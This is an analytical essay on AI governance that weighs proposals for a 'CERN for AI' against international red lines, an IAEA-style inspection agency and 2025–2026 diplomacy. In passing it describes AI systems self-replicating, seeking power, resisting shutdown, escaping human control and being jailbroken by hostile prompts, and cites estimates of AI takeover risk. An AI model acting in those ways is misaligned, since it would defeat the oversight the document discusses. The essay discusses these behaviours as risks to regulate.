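# Is a CERN for AI a distraction from red lines, and when should one be built?

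## What a CERN for AI and a red line are

"CERN for AI" refers to several different proposals for a large, publicly backed, multinational institution for artificial intelligence. The name comes from CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, a physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states jointly govern and fund. A red line is a prohibition on a specified AI behaviour, use or capability, meant to hold regardless of the benefits of crossing it.

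Governments could in principle have both a joint laboratory and red lines, but some advocates of red lines call the laboratory a distraction because they think the effort would do more good if spent on limits. They first want limits that legally bind those who accept them, rather than voluntary pledges, and then an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each side thus models its proposal on an existing nuclear institution, but CERN and the IAEA do very different work.

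### CERN and the IAEA today

CERN was created by a treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*. The treaty limits CERN to "nuclear research of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and work essentially related to it, and bars it from work for military requirements. It also requires CERN to publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available (official British text, FCDO 1960).

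CERN has more than twenty member states. Each sends two delegates to the governing council, one for its government and one for its scientists, and has one vote, according to Chatham House, a London policy institute that has examined whether the model would suit AI. The member governments also control the money. CERN's *Financial Protocol Annexed to the Convention* requires the director-general to submit detailed budget estimates for the coming year to the council by 1 September. To join, a country needs scientists who can contribute visibly to the research and an industrial base that can take part in procurement, as a speaker explained during a visit to CERN recorded in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 4* (2026).

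In return, CERN's members get machines that none of them could build alone. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on the Large Hadron Collider, its main particle accelerator, over about a decade. But CERN doesn't inspect anyone and has no authority over what physicists do elsewhere. Chatham House points out that setting technical standards has not been its role either.

The IAEA sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must accept the agency's safeguards. These are inspections and accounting that check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. This is verification, meaning checking by someone other than the party concerned. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, an inspector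 who finds a breach should report it to the director-general, who should report it to the 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board agrees there is a breach, it must tell the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council.

The agency has few other powers of its own. It can withdraw its nuclear assistance and suspend a member's privileges, but it cannot impose economic sanctions or use force.

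In the current case, the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. It referred the matter to the Security Council nearly fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, as reported in IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to The Express Tribune (2026), and Russia and China hold vetoes on the Security Council. The agency had already stopped almost all safeguards work in Iran on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked the country, according to Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. An agency of this type can therefore establish and publish a breach if its inspectors can get in, but governments decide how to respond, and they may disagree.

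### What a red line needs

A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, separates prohibitions on how people use AI from prohibitions on what AI systems themselves do. Its example of a prohibited use is mass surveillance of public spaces. This rule binds whoever operates the system, which may still be capable of such surveillance. The post classes autonomous self-replication, in which a system copies or improves itself without human approval, as a behavioural red line. Developers would have to build the system so that it never crosses this line, even when a user tells it to, which amounts to a ban on the capability.

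Such a rule needs a definition precise enough to test against. Self-replication is fairly easy to define because it involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is much harder. It is unclear whether it includes giving a persuasive answer to a question, or trying to get more computing power for a user's harmless task. The post tentatively proposes a definition that bars the system from actions that leave it substantially more able to achieve goals in future. That would arguably also bar an agent from renting extra servers at its owner's request. The suggested remedy is to specify what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then work through cases until the grey area between them is negligible.

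The post puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show in advance that their system will stay within the line, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must demonstrate a very low probability of failure before switching it on. On whether the developers of today's large language models can do this, the post concludes, "Probably they cannot." Nobody can reliably trace why such a model produces a given output, and a low average error rate is little comfort when hostile users search for the rare prompt that gets past the safeguards. Taken literally, a red line with this burden of proof might therefore keep most current models off the market. Supporters may welcome that, but it makes a red line a far more demanding measure than the phrase suggests.

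Finally, crossing a red line must have a consequence. For harms that nobody can undo, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI, a fine comes too late, and the post favours a rule that keeps a system out of use if it fails the test. Some authority must then have the legal power to withhold permission. A few red lines are already law. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans social scoring, the rating of people by their conduct. Others are voluntary promises, like the safety commitments that 20 technology organisations signed at the Seoul AI summit. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, asks governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026.

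### From Geneva to Brussels

The label "CERN for AI" is older than the present alarm about AI and originally had a different purpose. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) traces the label's first public airing to a talk by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI methods then in fashion, at the 2017 AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. According to TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017), he cited nearby CERN, with its thousands of researchers from over 20 countries, and said, "Maybe we need to have a model like that for AI".

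Marcus gave his reasons the same year in a New York Times article, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. He argued that university laboratories were too small for a problem like teaching machines to read, and that companies had the resources but spent them on narrow commercial tasks such as placing advertisements. OpenAI, with about 50 staff, was tiny next to CERN. He wanted an international mission to build machines that could read and to make the results a public good.

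That argument has aged unevenly. Companies did take on the large problems after all, and by late 2025 the seven biggest US technology firms were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI centres and products, as reported in Science|Business' *As Trump launches the Genesis Mission, experts ask*. What survives is the claim that profit-seeking firms will neglect work that does not pay. Marcus himself carried it over to safety in October 2023, when he called for a CERN for AI safety and described his original idea as one about AI for medicine. (The newspaper article proposed a mission to teach machines to read, and mentioned medicine only once, as an example of a grander project for later.)

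Marcus (2023) recalled in *Controlling AI* that the 2017 proposal met with "relatively little response", but the label spread. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* page shows that a European network of AI laboratories has used it since 2018. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called for a CERN for AI and, in the same week, for something like an IAEA for AI, apparently without seeing them as rivals. In March 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a distributed institute that would give academic scientists computing power and data. Science|Business reported complaints that the plan was too narrow, was too scattered across Europe and lacked a concrete budget.

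Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, took up the comparison in her political guidelines of 18 July 2024. She proposed a European AI Research Council to pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN" (quoted in Centre for Future Generations, *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment*). She was comparing a funding approach to CERN's. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, turned this into a "call for a CERN for AI" in its own blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*.

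People have since used the term more broadly. Hogan (2025), in *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step*, reported on an EU plan for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres. The plan had been called a "CERN for AI" although it was a public-private partnership, whereas CERN depends on governments. Switzerland's International Computation and AI Network has also drawn on the analogy.

According to a second-hand summary, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". The institute is a Geneva think tank, founded in 2021, that works on diplomacy over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The summary lists four purposes: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to secure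 computing power for Europe, and a joint effort to build frontier models. This range of purposes is better supported than the exact count, since GCSP describes a similar range. GCSP adds that proposals differ on whether to have one central site, a distributed network or only a shared fund.

### Three kinds of joint project

A proposal's effect on the companies now building frontier AI matters most for the dispute over red lines. Most proposals fall into three kinds based on that effect.

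A merged frontier project would absorb or replace the leading companies' competing efforts to develop the most capable AI systems. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* for a single project that would be highly secure, safe and transparent. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, has also proposed a facility that would centralise the training of frontier models.

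A catch-up laboratory would be a new public institution that builds its own models without restraining the leading companies or any other developer. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* is a clear example. It would give Europe the computing infrastructure for its own frontier models, with the aim of promoting economic performance, security and trustworthy AI.

A safety research centre would study and test AI, but it would not build frontier models or have any power to stop others from building them. This is close to what Marcus wanted in 2023.

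Some schemes fit none of the three well. The scientific advisers' institute, for example, would help academics use AI in their research, which has little to do with frontier development or its dangers.

Chatham House gives the fullest account of what the safety research centre might achieve. The centre could produce goods that companies have little commercial reason to supply, such as benchmarks for model robustness, auditing tools, and datasets for detecting harmful biases. It could offer researchers a career outside the large technology firms. As an intergovernmental body with legal immunities and direct government funding, it might also negotiate access to several companies' models at once and compare them in a way that no single laboratory could.

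Getting that access would be difficult because the centre would probably not control the most capable systems. It would have to rely on companies for models, training data and design details that they prefer to keep private. Companies have made voluntary commitments to let selected researchers in, but Chatham House doubts how meaningful these are without hard regulatory requirements. Even the mildest of the three kinds of joint project therefore depends on regulation, because without a legal duty to share, companies would choose what the centre's staff saw. Even with such a duty, the centre would miss some risks that appear only once people put a system to a particular use. Chatham House also warns that focusing on purely technical fixes "could prove a distraction" from regulation and accountability, although it thinks a joint institution could complement treaties and domestic law.

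The comparison with CERN fits some of the three kinds better than others. A safety research centre could publish most of what it finds, as CERN does. A merged frontier project would hold systems of great commercial and military value, and the high security Brundage insists on is hard to reconcile with a rule that all results become generally available. A catch-up laboratory would have to decide whether to publish its models or protect them from competitors, a choice CERN's physicists don't face because of its treaty.

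A joint project can coexist with limits. The Future of Life Institute's plan pairs a central training facility with an agency that would monitor and verify safe practice, and Sunak asked for both at once. But governments have limited money and diplomatic attention, and a combined plan can still fail if the easier half gets all the money and attention. The open questions are whether joint projects and limits compete for the same effort, and which should come first if governments want both.

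## The argument that a CERN for AI is a distraction

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, executive director of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), argued in a memo published online in 2026 that a CERN for AI is a distraction. He has a stake in the question, because he is asking people to favour his own campaign. *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, a CeSIA funding appeal from late 2025, names him as the initiator and co-lead of the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

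Segerie distinguishes between the kinds of joint project that people mean by a CERN for AI. He thinks a merged frontier project, combined with a pause, would help safety most, but he sees almost no chance of it happening. A catch-up laboratory is the version with political backing, mainly in Europe, but he expects it to stay two or three generations of models behind the leading companies unless they pause. A safety research centre would leave those companies free to carry on as before. If he is right, the versions that governments might build would do little for safety.

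The rest of the argument depends on Segerie's belief that the main bottleneck in AI safety is enforcement and political will, and that more research and development would help less. He says that people who think a catastrophe could come within months or years, and who want to reduce the risk, should ask for international regulation openly rather than hope to get it indirectly through a CERN for AI. He accepts that anyone who rejects his premises might reach a different conclusion.

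He then argues that red lines already have momentum. At Seoul, companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and China's premier, Li Qiang, has said that AI development needs a line that nobody may cross. Segerie therefore recommends an international agreement on red lines now, followed by an inspection agency modelled on the IAEA. He sees the same order in the EU's AI Act, the nuclear non-proliferation regime and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Global Call's drafters considered asking for the agency too, but left it out mostly to win more support, because "IAEA for AI" sounded technocratic to non-specialists.

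### The exception for a pause with joint development

Segerie would happily back a joint project that came with a credible pause and brought Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI together, but he doesn't expect one. He thinks the heads of these companies have too much ego, and that merging rivals is much harder than creating a new institution. He expects even Mistral, a French developer that he places generations behind the leaders, to resist. He therefore has no objection in principle to countries or companies developing AI together, only to the joint projects he considers likely.

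In a follow-up comment he wrote with the AI model Claude, he claims that almost nobody explicitly argues for the merger. Brundage does argue for one, although he offers his plan as one scenario to encourage discussion and says he won't fully defend it.

Some company leaders have shown interest in a pause. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate one if all the other big AI companies were willing. He replied, "I think so," and added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as they neared artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Robert Wright reported the exchange in a newsletter quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

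In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. Segerie called this pause "very minimal", and OpenAI acted alone. This pause and a conditional yes from the head of another company fall well short of the pause he would support, but they make that pause seem less unlikely than the merger.

### How much a catch-up laboratory could do

Segerie objects that a new public laboratory would lag behind the leading companies and that a lagging laboratory is of little use for safety.

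The laboratory would probably lag behind the frontier. The Centre for Future Generations estimated that its European laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years, or roughly €10–12 billion a year, a small fraction of what the largest US technology firms spend on AI. A co-author of one European blueprint for a CERN for AI has since moved away from a publicly funded effort to compete directly at the frontier. Still, "two or three generations" is Segerie's estimate, and the gap would depend on how much money, computing power and talent the laboratory could get.

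A laboratory that lagged behind the companies might still be useful. It couldn't set an example that they had to follow, but researchers could use somewhat older models to develop methods for examining what happens inside a system, and governments could use the laboratory to train future inspectors. Some dangers appear only in the most capable systems, however, so the staff would still need access to the companies' models. If the laboratory caught up, it would add a competitor to the race that worries Segerie. On safety grounds alone, a catch-up laboratory is therefore a weak first choice, but that doesn't show that it takes anything away from red lines.

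His objection to a safety research centre is that it would lack the power to change companies' incentives, which is a separate concern from lag. The objection holds only if enforcement is what is missing and the inspection agency he prefers would provide more of it.

### Are red lines any more realistic?

Segerie dismisses the merged project because it is politically unrealistic. Red lines should face the same test.

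CeSIA sought $150,000 to $400,000 for diplomatic work in 2026, but its appeal had raised nothing with nine days left. Longview Philanthropy had recommended CeSIA for $2 million over two years, but none of that money had arrived. CeSIA planned to persuade the G7 to commit in June to building the capacity for a coordinated slowdown of AI development, and then to secure a UN General Assembly resolution on red lines in September. It said it would have to drop its more ambitious diplomacy if no government championed the cause.

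The G7 result fell short by Segerie's own account. In his 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he reports that the G7 put child safety first among AI risks. The ministerial declaration covered cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but left out loss of control over AI.

More encouragingly, the essay also reports that 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number was doubling about every five and a half months. But by its count, only about three push for safety even when it does them some political harm. In a later forum comment, Segerie says that 22 countries have signed a call, co-initiated by Finland, to keep AI "under human control". Such support is growing quickly, but it doesn't commit anyone to a binding limit.

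Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, supports an inspection agency but says that building such institutions may take years or decades. If catastrophe could come within months, an IAEA for AI may arrive too late, just as a laboratory may. Segerie's urgency is therefore a much stronger argument for limits that existing national authorities can enforce than for the agency.

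The dilemma that Segerie identifies for joint projects also applies to red lines. Governments could probably agree on a general declaration, but it would restrain nobody. A rule that puts the burden of proof on developers could matter a great deal, but it would be very hard to negotiate because most current models might fail it.

He answers that the parties to a treaty can begin with modest duties and tighten them later, as he says governments did with the Montreal Protocol, whereas a catch-up laboratory has no obvious way of growing into a pause. This makes red lines more promising over time if governments do come back to tighten the first agreement. But it doesn't show that demanding red lines are any closer to being achieved than a merged project.

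### Political will or research

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives several examples of known precautions that nobody enforces. One is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. The US government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but the law still doesn't require it. Another example comes from SaferAI's ratings of how AI companies manage risk. The highest score was 35 per cent, for Anthropic, but a company that adopted every best practice found in the industry would have scored 59 per cent.

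These ratings only partly support Segerie. The gap between 35 and 59 per cent represents precautions that at least one company already takes and that regulators could require of the rest. But forcing every company to match the best current practice would still leave them 41 points short, because no company takes the remaining precautions. Companies may be able to close some of that gap by borrowing methods from older industries, which takes willingness more than research.

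Segerie also points out that US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. This is a good reason for a think tank to write fewer papers and meet more legislators. But it has little bearing on a CERN for AI, because the ratio covers people working on policy, while a joint laboratory would mainly employ scientists and engineers.

He also cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at about 45 per cent if the world keeps trying about as hard as it does now, and at about 7 per cent under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. More recent figures put the risk under such an agreement at about 19 per cent. These are one person's rough guesses. Greenblatt also assumes that an agreement helps partly by allowing time to apply technical safety research, so the value of political will depends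 partly on having research to apply.

The harder problem for Segerie is that a government can't enforce a red line that nobody knows how to measure. CeSIA reports that companies set different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI gives the example of a fivefold acceleration, Anthropic gives a twofold one, and some companies have no thresholds at all. One of the two tracks in CeSIA's plan is therefore technical work with the companies' safety teams to agree on common definitions.

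The Global Call doesn't commit to any specific red line. Segerie has explained that including one would probably have killed the project, and that even the core team was too unsure about the wording. He thought some versions they considered would have done more harm than good. The drafters left specific red lines out partly because of coalition politics and partly because they didn't know which rule would be right.

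In other comments, Segerie concedes that nobody can yet tell whether today's models are aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue what their developers intend. He also agrees that much of the research needed for the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act, has not come quickly enough. The Future Society, which helped launch the Global Call, makes a similar point about evidence. Its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) argues that governments need systems for monitoring AI incidents in order to identify, refine and enforce red lines.

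How much this weakens the argument depends on the red line. The missing research is a serious obstacle to banning something as hard to define as power-seeking. A limit on the computing power used to train a model is much simpler, since inspectors would mostly need to locate chips and check how their owners use them. Segerie now says that enforcing a compute-based pause looks far easier than having a body judge whether companies comply with a standard. Limiting compute would avoid most of the measurement problem, but it would also stop harmless work.

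Regulation can also prompt the research it needs. When the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, needed evaluations and benchmarks, it asked outside organisations to produce them, and several formed consortia to do so without a joint laboratory. Segerie adds that companies won't volunteer data that might justify restricting them, so some of the evidence will appear only after a law requires it. That seems right, and it means governments needn't wait for the science to be finished before they start regulating. But the example also makes the choice between research and political will less sharp, because the AI Office needed the consortia's results to enforce the law.

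### Whose effort would be diverted

A CERN for AI is a distraction, in the strict sense, only if it uses effort that would otherwise have gone to red lines and done more good there. It could be a poor idea for other reasons. To show that it is a distraction, a critic has to identify a person or organization that could have worked on either and show that they would have chosen red lines if the project had not been an option. Evidence could include a foreign ministry dropping red lines from a summit agenda to make room for a laboratory, or a foundation moving a grant from treaty work to designing a CERN for AI. Showing that one idea has far more money than the other would not be enough.

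The two are least likely to compete over money. The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would cost at least 75,000 times the upper target of CeSIA's appeal, even if one treats euros and dollars as equal. European governments would pay for the laboratory from research and industry budgets, while CeSIA was asking private donors. If the EU cancelled the laboratory, officials would probably spend the money on another industrial project, not on a treaty campaign.

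It isn't clear how much public money has gone to anything resembling CERN. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* reports a complaint that the Commission uses CERN's name for initiatives that don't follow its model. If so, most of what the Commission has spent under that popular name has gone to other things.

Advocates' time is much scarcer. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie estimates that about 500 people work in AI safety governance and that only a fifth of them do advocacy. To his knowledge, fewer than five core AI safety organisations spend any time engaging with the UN. In a field this small, it would be a noticeable loss if two or three people switched to promoting a laboratory.

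There is some overlap among these people. The Simon Institute, which catalogued proposals for a CERN for AI, is also listed among the advisers and partners in CeSIA's appeal, though studying such proposals is not the same as campaigning for them. CeSIA also says that like-minded organisations active at the UN told it they would not work on red lines. If they chose to promote a joint project instead, that would suggest diversion, but they might just as well have preferred other safety work or thought red lines would fail.

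The distraction argument is most plausible when applied to politicians' attention. A head of government has time for only a few AI initiatives, and a new laboratory offers jobs, prestige and a site to open. A leader who has announced one can also claim to have acted on AI, which may reduce the pressure to accept limits. Segerie calls the CERN pitch seductive for similar reasons, and he observes that Ursula von der Leyen, who has used the comparison with CERN, has not spoken about AI risks in a long time. This fits the distraction argument, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that European leaders worry about falling behind economically and would neglect red lines even if nobody had suggested a laboratory.

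Segerie himself weakens the distraction argument in his follow-up comment, where he says that people concerned with AI safety mostly discuss an IAEA for AI, while people concerned with European industrial policy mostly discuss a CERN for AI. If he is right, most people who promote a CERN for AI would not have campaigned for red lines anyway, so persuading them to stop would free little effort for a treaty.

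The remaining argument is advice to people who already care most about safety and could work on either the laboratory or red lines. Segerie can tell them that the laboratory has plenty of supporters and that red lines need their help more. This claim is narrower than the word "distraction" suggests, but it is easier to defend because he doesn't have to show that the laboratory has drawn anyone away from red lines.

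### What each institution could add to limits

Segerie's objection that a research centre could not enforce rules also applies to the agency he prefers, since the IAEA relies on governments to punish breaches. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage describes a version of such an agency with access to the supply chains for computing power, which would let it locate and inspect the largest data centres. He argues from the Iranian case that this would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. An article in Lawfare examines Iran, Syria and Russia, as well as the record of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verifies the ban on those weapons. It concludes that anyone proposing an IAEA for AI must account for both bodies' well-documented difficulties.

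The agency still has an advantage over a research centre, because a treaty could give its inspectors a right of entry. But Segerie himself is sceptical that a global standards body regulating both China and the United States would have enough power, and he says he would not rely entirely on a new international body. He also writes that states are unlikely to respect red lines without credible verification, yet he wants the red lines first, so in its early years the treaty would depend on what national authorities and intelligence services could find out.

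Supporters of a joint project reply that it could make limits easier to accept. A treaty that only imposes bans offers little to a country that hopes to benefit from AI, while a shared laboratory would give it something in return for signing. The plan that pairs a central training facility with a monitoring agency takes this approach. Belfield, who worked on it with a $15,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, described the two institutions as reinforcing each other. Under the plan, only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could accumulate large amounts of computing power.

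This is a good reply to the claim that the two must compete. But the main inducement in Belfield's design is access to advanced chips, which governments that control the chip supply could offer without building a laboratory. A laboratory would strengthen the offer if it gave members something they could not buy, such as a share in the results of frontier research. A catch-up laboratory would have less of that to give than a merged project.

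The other reply is that limits on AI depend on scientific research. The Centre for Future Generations argues that making advanced AI safe is an unsolved scientific problem and that regulation alone won't be enough. It may well be right about the problem, but the centre it proposes would cost tens of billions of euros, mostly because it would build frontier models. A centre that only developed tests for inspectors would need far less computing power and could start while diplomats were still negotiating. Segerie's argument counts less against this kind of centre than against the other projects governments might realistically build, especially if the red lines they want concern how AI systems behave.

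## Red lines in diplomacy since 2025

Segerie's memo recommends putting limits first, which makes sense only if governments could agree on them fairly soon. Two diplomatic efforts show how realistic that is. Since September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines has asked governments to prohibit the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI in general. For more than a decade, diplomats have also discussed a narrower subject, lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving the strike. A ban on using such weapons without meaningful human control is one of the Global Call's example red lines, so these talks show how governments behave once they start negotiating one.

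The results of both efforts can look better than they are, because governments and companies announce many things that restrain nobody. It helps to ask whether each announcement creates a legal duty, whether an outsider checks compliance, and whether the wording is specific enough to tell what would violate it.

### What the Global Call asks for

CeSIA launched the call with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly opened its high-level week, when national leaders gather in New York. Their announcement on the online forum LessWrong, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, reported more than 200 individual signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, and more than 70 organisations. By July 2026 the campaign's website, which has the same title, listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

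The signatories include former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Several prominent Chinese researchers and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai also signed. The list includes some sitting legislators but no governments.

Gary Marcus, who first proposed a CERN for AI, signed the call for red lines, and so did the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the European blueprint. Prominent supporters of a joint project evidently don't regard red lines as a rival cause, though signing takes little effort and doesn't show how the Centre divides its staff's time.

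The call urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026, which gave them 15 months. The organisers' own timetable was more modest. They hoped that governments would endorse some initial lines at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and that the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance would produce a clearer list in July. By the end of the year, they hoped, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them. Even if all of this had happened on time, governments would only have started to negotiate an enforceable limit by the end of 2026.

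The website gives examples of the lines that governments might choose. Among the uses it would prohibit are:

- giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons
- killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- AI systems that pass themselves off as human

The behavioural lines would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. They would also prohibit systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and systems that nobody can immediately shut down after humans lose control of them.

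The organisers have since added lines on children's safety and on AI that manipulates large populations more persuasively than human experts could. They also made the cyber line more precise. It now covers, for instance, systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. This is closer to something an inspector could test, although someone would still have to decide how much faster and over what period.

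The organisers say that red lines of this sort already exist, but their examples mostly show how rarely governments make a rule both binding and specific. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation that calls for prohibiting the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but it is not legally binding. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. That principle is narrow and clear, but neither side inspects the other's compliance. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that join it. It requires AI systems to be compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no rules for particular technologies.

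### Why the call names no agency and no lines

The drafters left an inspection agency out of the call's text to win more support. The call's website suggests a treaty, national regulators that would license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international technical body, modelled on the IAEA, that could check any company or country. On LessWrong, the organisers said that an agency able to inspect AI companies "would help tremendously".

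They said this in reply to a reader who objected to one of their precedents, the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty has weak verification provisions, and the Soviet Union violated it. The organisers said this difficulty was why the call mentions verification and enforcement. However, the call does not commit anyone to inspections, and it leaves the hardest part of the agreement to the negotiators.

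The LessWrong user habryka objected that the call also left the red lines unspecified. Segerie replied by citing coalition politics and doubts about the wording. This is a good explanation of why the campaign attracted so many signatures, since a former president can sign a call for unspecified limits without giving anything up. It is less reassuring about a treaty, because a government that signs one has to know which of its companies' systems it would be banning.

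The organisers made a similar trade-off when they left out the word "extinction". They said the word would have stopped most of the heads of state and organisations from signing, and that policymakers found the loss of "meaningful human control" more concrete. This choice seems reasonable, because control is also what a rule would have to protect.

Other forum readers found problems with the example lines. One asked whether the most important line was one against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The organisers answered that the line on self-improvement would cover its precursors. The reader pointed out that AI companies already use AI to write code, evaluate models and help design hardware. If the rule banned only fully autonomous self-improvement, a company could comply by having an employee rubber-stamp the system's decisions. The reader suggested limiting capability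 directly, using a test such as how well AI agents run small businesses.

Another reader worried that a ban on self-replication would cover evolutionary algorithms, harmless programs that copy and vary candidate solutions to a problem. A third replied that copying inside a contained program is very different from software that spreads across the internet. Negotiators could write that distinction into a treaty, but it is missing from the example, which refers to any AI system capable of replicating itself without explicit authorisation.

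Some of this work has begun. In the six months after the launch the campaign held six workshops in five countries, and it reports talking to diplomats from more than twenty. The same six risks came up at every workshop:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- harm to children

The organisers say that these risks came up independently. The agreement is encouraging, although the campaign convened the workshops and four of the six risks were already among the examples it published at launch. Agreeing on a list of risks is also much easier than agreeing on a threshold for any one of them.

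By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the call demands. Progress through the General Assembly had been so slow that in late November the UN secretary-general was still asking states to begin discussions.

### What governments and companies promised in autumn 2026

Political attention did increase sharply in the autumn. The main initiatives from late September to the end of November compare as follows.

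| Initiative | Binding? | Verified? | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue, 25 September | No | No | No, it is an agreement to talk |
| White House accord, 29 September | No | Partly, through an external auditor | On company procedures, not on what AI may do |
| Paris Call, 9 November | No | Partly, through independent evaluations | On developers' duties, with no shared risk limit |
| António Guterres's proposed framework, 23 November | Undecided | Proposed | Not yet |
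| Altman and Brockman's proposal, 30 November | No | No checker named | A measure, but no first limit |

Much of this activity began at the United Nations. On 21 September leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, issued his own call that month, but his office cannot bind governments. France raised loss of control at the UN Security Council, which met on AI on 23 September. The Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China, where the leading developers are, can each veto them.

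Two days later the US and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". They planned to hold the next exchange by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). As announced, the dialogue sets no limits on AI. But a treaty on frontier AI would have little effect without these two governments, so regular talks between them could matter more than a declaration by many smaller states.

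On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the accord as mainly self-regulation. An outside auditor can help, but it can only check a company against the rules the company has adopted. No law requires the signatories to follow the accord.

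The most detailed of these texts is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting President Macron hosted on 9 November with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them attending by video. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed at first. Ten AI companies joined them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussion.

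In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and signatories would put the non-sensitive results in a public repository. Developers promise to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and build in shutdown mechanisms. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the fullest account of these commitments.

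Several of the Paris Call's commitments are concrete enough for an outsider to see whether a company has kept them, but the Call sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. The French communiqué gives neither a timetable nor sanctions (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). CeSIA's complaint that the declaration lacks teeth is accurate, but a later treaty would also need evaluation methods and incident reports, and governments obtained promises of both in a single meeting.

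UN Secretary-General Guterres went further in Barbados on 23 November, asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight, as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. But in the appeal he issued from the summit, he asked states only to "begin discussions" on it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). His term ends in December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the deadline.

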